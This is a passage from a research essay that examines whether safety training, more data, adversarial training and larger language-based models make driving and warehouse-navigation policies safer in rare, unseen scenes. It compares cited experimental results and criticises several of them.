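The robot runs a navigation network from *X-MOBILITY* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) that was trained in simulated warehouses. The network first learned how its surroundings change as the robot moves, using 160,000 camera frames recorded while the robot acted at random. It then learned what to do by imitating Nav2, a conventional route planner, on another 100,000 frames. Liu and colleagues judged it by how often it reached its destination, how long it took and how smoothly it moved. Stopping in front of a gap that is too narrow would not improve its score on any of these measures.

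Bulat and colleagues narrowed an aisle with heavy slabs, carts with pallets, or stacks of cartons, and tested each width five times. The robot could always have gone round through the neighbouring aisle, but it never tried to. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on demonstrations from the aisles with slabs and carts, and kept the cartons for testing.

| Obstacle | Clean passes before | Clean passes after | Stops at blocked gaps before | Stops at blocked gaps after |
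|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs | 23 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Carts and pallets | 6 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Cartons (not in the extra training) | 11 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The table shows the version in which training could change the whole network. Its results with the cartons are the most direct case so far of a model gaining skill while losing restraint. Average decision accuracy hides the loss because it rose from 0.34 to 0.50. A test that used only passable gaps would also hide it, because clean passes there rose from 40 out of 115 to all 115.

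A second version differed from the original only in the last part of the network, which turns its internal picture of the scene into movement commands. It also went ahead at all 15 blocked gaps between cartons. Its skill improved less evenly. It could get through gaps between cartons as narrow as about 1.05 metres, compared with 1.50 for the original, but with the slabs it made only 21 clean passes, down from 23.

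This second version helps to locate the loss. If the earlier parts of the network were unchanged, the last part still received whatever information had led the robot to stop before. The stops must then have disappeared because the last part used that information differently, so a failure to detect the cartons is an unlikely explanation. It is uncertain what the information was. The original robot's tendency to wait, even at passable gaps, may have been partly learned from Nav2, which Liu and colleagues found often failed or hesitated in narrow corridors.

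The extra demonstrations are the most likely cause, but Bulat and colleagues report only which aisles they came from, not how many showed a blocked gap. If few or none did, "drive through the gap" fitted all or nearly all of the extra training, as "move right" fitted the training in CoinRun, and little or nothing in the extra training taught the robot to keep stopping.

The finding also rests on narrow evidence. The original robot stopped at blocked gaps only in the aisle with cartons, so the other two aisles could not show a loss of restraint. The whole change comes from three blocked widths with five runs each. The researchers checked that the warehouse simulation repeats exactly and that only the network's random choices vary, which rules out simulator noise. But they tested only one robot with one network, and a warehouse robot that bumps into cartons has much less to learn about harm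 than a car does.

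## Do safety training, more data and larger models help in unseen rare cases?

Extra training made the warehouse robot better at passing through gaps, but it no longer stopped at blocked ones. That result comes from one robot and a narrow set of demonstrations. Other researchers have made broader changes to how driving software learns, by penalizing harm, adding roads to the training data, staging dangerous traffic or using larger models. If rare failures come from a general competence gap, changes that make a car drive better should also make it safer in scenes it hasn't encountered.

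### Training with a limit on harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer who wants safe driving subtracts points for each crash, and a policy can make up for crashes with extra progress. Constrained training keeps two separate totals for each trip, a reward $R$ for progress and a cost $C$ for harm. It looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays below a limit $d$. The usual method turns the limit into a price:

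$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta - \lambda\,(C_\theta - d)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network and $\lambda$ is the price of harm. When the average cost is above the limit, training raises $\lambda$ and the policy becomes more cautious. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can drive more boldly.

The limit applies only to an average. If each crash counts as 1 and the limit is 1 per trip, a car that crashed once on every trip would still meet it. Even a much stricter limit would hardly protect a rare scene, since the scene barely affects this average or the average training error. After training, the penalty no longer applies, and nothing in the car checks the limit. Outside driving, Kwon and colleagues found in their 2026 diabetes study that policies that had met their constraints in training often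 violated safety requirements on unseen patients.

### More roads to learn from

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced *MetaDrive*, a simulator that builds maps from pieces such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. They trained policies on different numbers of maps and tested them on maps not used in training. A policy trained on a single map did much worse on new ones. As the number of training maps grew, the success rate on new maps kept rising, while crashes and driving off the road became far less common.

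Competence and safety therefore improved together, as we would expect from a general competence gap. But a crash ended the run in this experiment, so every crash was also a failure to arrive, and the arrival rate was very likely to rise when the crash rate fell.

Training on more generated maps did not help when the researchers tested the same policies on real road layouts and traffic recorded by Waymo. Replacing some of the generated training scenes with real ones did help. Extra data was useful when it resembled the test, which is discouraging for rare scenes because little training data resembles them.

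Results on "unseen" roads also depend on whether those roads were really absent from the training set. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that a default setting in MetaDrive limited the simulator to 100 scenarios, so test scenarios numbered from 10,000 upwards became numbers 0 to 19, which were in the training set. With this fault, two methods looked equally bad, with a catastrophe in about 40% of runs. The paper's remedy was to raise the limit to 10,000 scenarios, but by the formula it gives, number 10,000 would still become number 0, so its account of the fault or the repair must be incomplete. There is no evidence that the same fault affected Li and colleagues' results.

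### Denser traffic than in training

Measuring progress and safety separately gives a better test. Lin, Ding and colleagues did this in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2023), testing policies in MetaDrive with traffic 1.5 times denser than in training. The policies learned from 2,000 recorded drives by simulated drivers of varying aggression. They earned reward for distance, speed and arriving. Colliding or leaving the road added 1 to a separate safety cost and ended the run, and driving above 40 km/h added a small amount at every time step. The methods with an explicit constraint had a cost limit of 1 per run.

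The table compares a test without the denser traffic to one with it. ICIL imitates the recorded drivers, while the other methods use the cost directly.

| Method | Reward | Cost per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICIL | 123 → 88 | 11.07 → 7.29 | 76% → 32% |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 110 → 113 | 4.46 → 7.86 | 72% → 32% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 111 → 123 | 0.89 → 6.22 | 79% → 39% |
| CPQ | 9 → 7 | 1.05 → 0.71 | 0% → 0% |
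| FUSION (the paper's own method) | 140 → 117 | 0.52 → 0.90 | 90% → 82% |

BCQ-Lagrangian met the cost limit in the first test but exceeded it sixfold in denser traffic, while its reward rose by 10%. This looks like a failure specific to safety, and the policy did break a safety rule far more, but the sevenfold rise in cost doesn't mean seven times as many crashes. A collision or leaving the road ended the run, so these events could add at most 2 to the cost. Most of the total cost of 6.22 must have come from speeding, which also earns reward.

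The success rate is the better guide to crashes, although it also counts runs that took too long as failures. BCQ-Lagrangian's unsuccessful runs rose about threefold, from 21% to 61%, but its cost rose by a larger factor. FUSION's cost and unsuccessful runs rose by almost the same factor, 1.7 and 1.8 respectively. ICIL's success rate collapsed while its cost fell. Success fell for all seven methods that drove at all, but cost rose for only four. These results don't support a general rule that safety deteriorates faster than competence.

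A cost limit isn't enough by itself. In denser traffic, CPQ had the lowest cost because it stayed near the starting point.

FUSION's results suggest that safety training can carry over. In the test without denser traffic, FUSION was much safer than the drivers it had learned from, whose average cost was 16, and it reached its destination more often. One part of its training teaches the network to treat two situations as similar only if they have similar rewards, costs and likely next steps. Without that part, its success rate in dense traffic fell from 82% to 8% and its cost rose from 0.90 to 5.60. Attention to cost seems to have helped the car drive, although the researchers removed the reward and prediction signals at the same time. Dense traffic is also a fairly mild change compared with a street closed by firefighters.

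### Practising against an attacker

Developers can also train a car on generated dangerous scenes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a method that trains two programs against each other. One drives the car, and the other, the attacker, changes how other traffic moves in scenes recorded by Waymo. Training repeats four steps:

1. The attacker proposes several paths for another road user.
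2. A quick geometric calculation estimates how much reward the car would earn against each path, based on its recent driving.
3. The car trains mostly against the paths that would hurt it most.
4. The attacker learns to propose more paths of that kind, with a penalty for straying too far from normal traffic.

The attacker tries to reduce the car's total reward, so making the car stall at an intersection counts as well as making it crash.

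The table compares cars trained this way with cars trained on the original recordings. Each figure is an average over six learning algorithms, two of which use an explicit cost limit. The second row averages three kinds of attack from other methods.

| Test traffic | Trained on recordings: route completed | Trained on recordings: crashed | Trained with ADV-0: route completed | Trained with ADV-0: crashed |
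|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recorded traffic | 69.2% | 20.9% | 74.2% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar attackers | 63.5% | 33.9% | 70.4% | 25.0% |

Training on attacks improved both safety and progress, with no loss in ordinary traffic. It cut crashes by 24% in ordinary traffic and by 26% against unfamiliar attackers. These similar reductions suggest that the cars' driving improved in general, which supports the competence explanation. Even after this training, the cars crashed in about one in six ordinary scenes, so they still had much room to improve. A robotaxi fleet that seldom crashes might gain much less from the same training.

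Whether safety remained more fragile than competence depends on the measure. For cars trained with ADV-0, the unfamiliar attackers raised crashes by 57% but the uncompleted share of the route by only 15%. However, a broader safety penalty rose by 18%, about as much as the uncompleted share. The unfamiliar attackers were also mostly designed to cause collisions, which partly explains the rise in crashes.

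Recorded rare scenes avoid that problem. The researchers selected held-out Waymo scenes with very close encounters, hard braking or unusual movements. When the surrounding traffic could react, cars trained on ordinary recordings had a near miss in 90% of these scenes. Training with ADV-0 reduced that substantially, but cars still had a near miss in 63% of the scenes.

In the study, the same training reduced crashes by 26% for PlanTF and 23% for SMART, two existing planners. Both also completed more of their routes, but prioritizing safety more than before made them somewhat less efficient.

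The study also gives a mathematical guarantee about performance in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D},$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $V_{\max}$ its maximum, $\gamma$ the weight on later rewards and $D$ a measure of how far the attacker's traffic departs from normal. With the common choice of $\gamma = 0.99$, the subtracted term is about $140\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$. Unless $D$ is below about 0.00005, the term is larger than the maximum reward and the guarantee is of no practical use. An attacker that stayed so close to normal traffic would hardly be an attacker. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

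Other studies also found little or no loss in ordinary driving. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), cars trained with the paper's method, SAGE, made clearly more progress in ordinary traffic than cars trained with an older adversarial method, CAT. They completed 77% of the route, compared with 67% for CAT, and drove faster, averaging 9.3 against 7.2 in the simulator's units. The two methods had similar collision rates, 16% for SAGE and 18% for CAT, a difference well within the variation between runs.

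Ye and colleagues tested CAT themselves and found that, compared with training on recordings alone, it reduced the collision rate from 18.2% to 16.2% on held-out Waymo scenes and from 22.2% to 20.0% on nuScenes scenes. On nuScenes, though, the car left the road slightly more often. The reductions in collisions are not much larger than the variation between training runs. The test isn't fully independent of ADV-0, because the two studies share an author.

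### Larger models and models that write

Several recent driving models contain a language model and write a short description or plan before they choose a path. Their developers hope that general knowledge from text and images will help in scenes that driving data don't cover. Fail2Drive's paired routes can be used to compare these models with other kinds. Ling and colleagues collected results for 12 learned models, including their own, BLUE, and the table shows six of them.

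| Model | Sensors | Success, ordinary routes | Success, rare routes | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 |
| BLUE | Camera | 84.0% | 59.0% | 25.0 |
| AlignDrive | Cameras | 75.7% | 62.7% | 13.0 |
| BevAD | Cameras | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| TFv6 | Camera and laser | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 |
| BridgeDrive | Camera and laser | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 |

Models that drive ordinary routes well also tend to do well on rare ones. Across the 12 learned models, the correlation between the two success rates is 0.96, and a model that scores ten points higher on ordinary routes tends to score about seven points higher on rare ones. Three weak models account for part of this correlation, but it is still fairly strong among the other nine, at 0.76. However, the drop in success from ordinary to rare routes does not shrink reliably as models improve.

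Size seems to matter less than the rest of the design. SimLingo has at least 300 million trainable parameters and BevAD at least 25 million, yet BevAD did 14 points better on the rare routes. This isn't a controlled test of size, because the counts are minimums and the models also differ in their cameras and training. But it does show that a large language-based model doesn't automatically do better in unfamiliar scenes.

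BLUE comes closer to a controlled test of how language affects driving. Ling and colleagues at Bosch ran SimLingo with and without its written output on Bench2Drive's more ordinary routes. Writing improved the driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%, with no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a very small network, the gate, to decide at each moment whether SimLingo should write before acting, and left SimLingo itself unchanged.

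With the gate, SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67.3% to 76.2%, although it wrote in only about a fifth of the camera frames. Writing can evidently help if a model does it at the right moments. On Fail2Drive, the success rate rose by 4.7 points on ordinary routes and 4.0 on rare ones. BLUE therefore drove slightly better on both, but the gap between them did not narrow. The Fail2Drive results also come from BLUE's own developers, and four points on 100 routes is a small difference.

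Ling and colleagues also report progress and infractions separately for Longest6 v2, a set of long routes. The infraction score in the table starts at 1 and falls with each violation.

| Model | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 70% | 0.38 | 22 |
| CriticVLA | 66% | 0.55 | 34 |
| BLUE | 84% | 0.43 | 36 |

BLUE improved on SimLingo in both respects. CriticVLA, another language-based model, reached nearly the same driving score as BLUE but made much less progress and committed fewer violations. Because BLUE drove farther, it had more chances to break a rule, so the table doesn't show that it breaks more rules per mile. These routes are long rather than rare, so the figures don't show how either model would balance progress and safety at a fire scene.

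On recorded real driving, another language-based model, ReCogDrive, did slightly better when it didn't write text. Its progress score rose from 79.1 to 80.5, and its collision score, where higher is safer, rose from 97.6 to 98.2. But the model also uses a different method to produce its path when it doesn't write, so the text may not have caused the lower scores.

### What NVIDIA claims for Alpamayo

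NVIDIA makes the most prominent commercial case for language-based driving models. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), its Alpamayo model writes out its reasoning before a second network produces the car's path. The paper says the path correctly reflects the written reasoning. This claim needs testing, since Wagner and colleagues found frequent mismatches between reasoning and path in their reasoning models.

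NVIDIA's *What are the best platforms for training a self-driving model to reason* (2026) recommends Alpamayo 1.5, a model with 10 billion parameters, for situations outside a model's training experience. NVIDIA offers it with a simulator, 80,000 hours of driving video and three million written explanations of driving decisions. The page is marketing and reports no test results. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on an earlier version, thanks colleagues for vehicle testing, so NVIDIA has at least tried that version outside simulation. Ling and colleagues' Fail2Drive comparison doesn't include Alpamayo, so NVIDIA's claim about rare cases is plausible but hasn't been tested against rival models on the same paired routes.

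### Add more data, or find the failures?

The case for scale rests on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that learn from more data and computing power eventually beat systems people design by hand. Such methods are attractive for driving because nobody has to think of every odd scene in advance. A model that had learned what a closed road is could recognise one blocked in a way it had never seen, such as with flares, hay bales or a parked fire engine. Li and colleagues' results with more maps support part of this case.

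Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that scale is necessary but argue that it is far too slow by itself. They say that a network's average error typically falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the amount of data and $\alpha$ is usually below 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. Reducing it from one in 100 to one in a million takes

$$\left(10^{4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 10^{40}$$

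times as much, along with a similar increase in the size of the model.

They attribute the slow progress partly to the long tail. Suppose the $i$-th most common kind of scene has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. By their calculation, $\alpha$ is then $(\beta-1)/(2\beta)$, which gives 0.1 for $\beta = 1.25$. The result is sensitive to $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, $\alpha$ would be 0.25 and the same improvement would take $10^{16}$ times as much data, which is still out of reach. A more serious weakness is that the formula describes average error on a training task. Crashes could fall faster or more slowly, and the essay includes no crash data.

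Their alternative is to look for kinds of scene in which the model fails repeatedly, then concentrate training on the worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right],$$

where $s$ is a kind of scene, $G(s)$ produces many variations of it and $\ell$ is the model's error. Averaging over variations prevents one mislabelled image from dominating the training. Mobileye's tool, Meteor, proposes a description of a failure, searches millions of hours of driving for similar scenes, and generates more if it finds too few. It then checks that the model fails on those too. If a scene makes up one ten-millionth of the data and Meteor raises it to 1% of a training set, its weight rises 100,000-fold.

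Ye and colleagues provide some independent support for choosing data carefully. Every training method they compared drew on the same 400 Waymo scenes and ran for the same number of steps. A schedule that changed the mix of scenes in six stages raised success on held-out Waymo scenes from 79.6% to 85.4% and reduced collisions from 18.2% to 13.2%. On nuScenes, the schedule made the car more competent without noticeably reducing collisions. Success rose by 3.6 points, mostly because the car stayed on the road more often, while collisions fell only from 22.2% to 21.9%.

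Mobileye's argument assumes that a developer can fix a failure after finding it. Waymo had already identified its school-bus fault when it updated its fleet, but its cars still passed stopped buses afterwards. Meteor also counts a failure as reproducible only if it can describe the failure in words, which may exclude some that nobody has a name for. Finding failures is probably a bottleneck for scenes that rarely appear in the data, but it can't be the only one.

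### How far safety has followed competence

In most of these experiments, cars that drove better also crashed less. This is good evidence that a general lack of competence causes many failures in unfamiliar traffic, at least for simulated cars that still crash often. In the exceptions, such as SAGE in ordinary traffic and the six-stage schedule on nuScenes, progress improved but collisions hardly changed. Collisions did not become clearly more frequent as competence improved in any experiment that reported the two separately.

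Competence has been a much less reliable predictor of whether a model stops when the road is closed. BridgeDrive has the highest success rate of the 12 learned models on Fail2Drive's rare routes, yet it drove into the parked cars at every blocked width in Bulat and colleagues' test. TFv6 stopped every time in that test but scored about four points lower on Fail2Drive.
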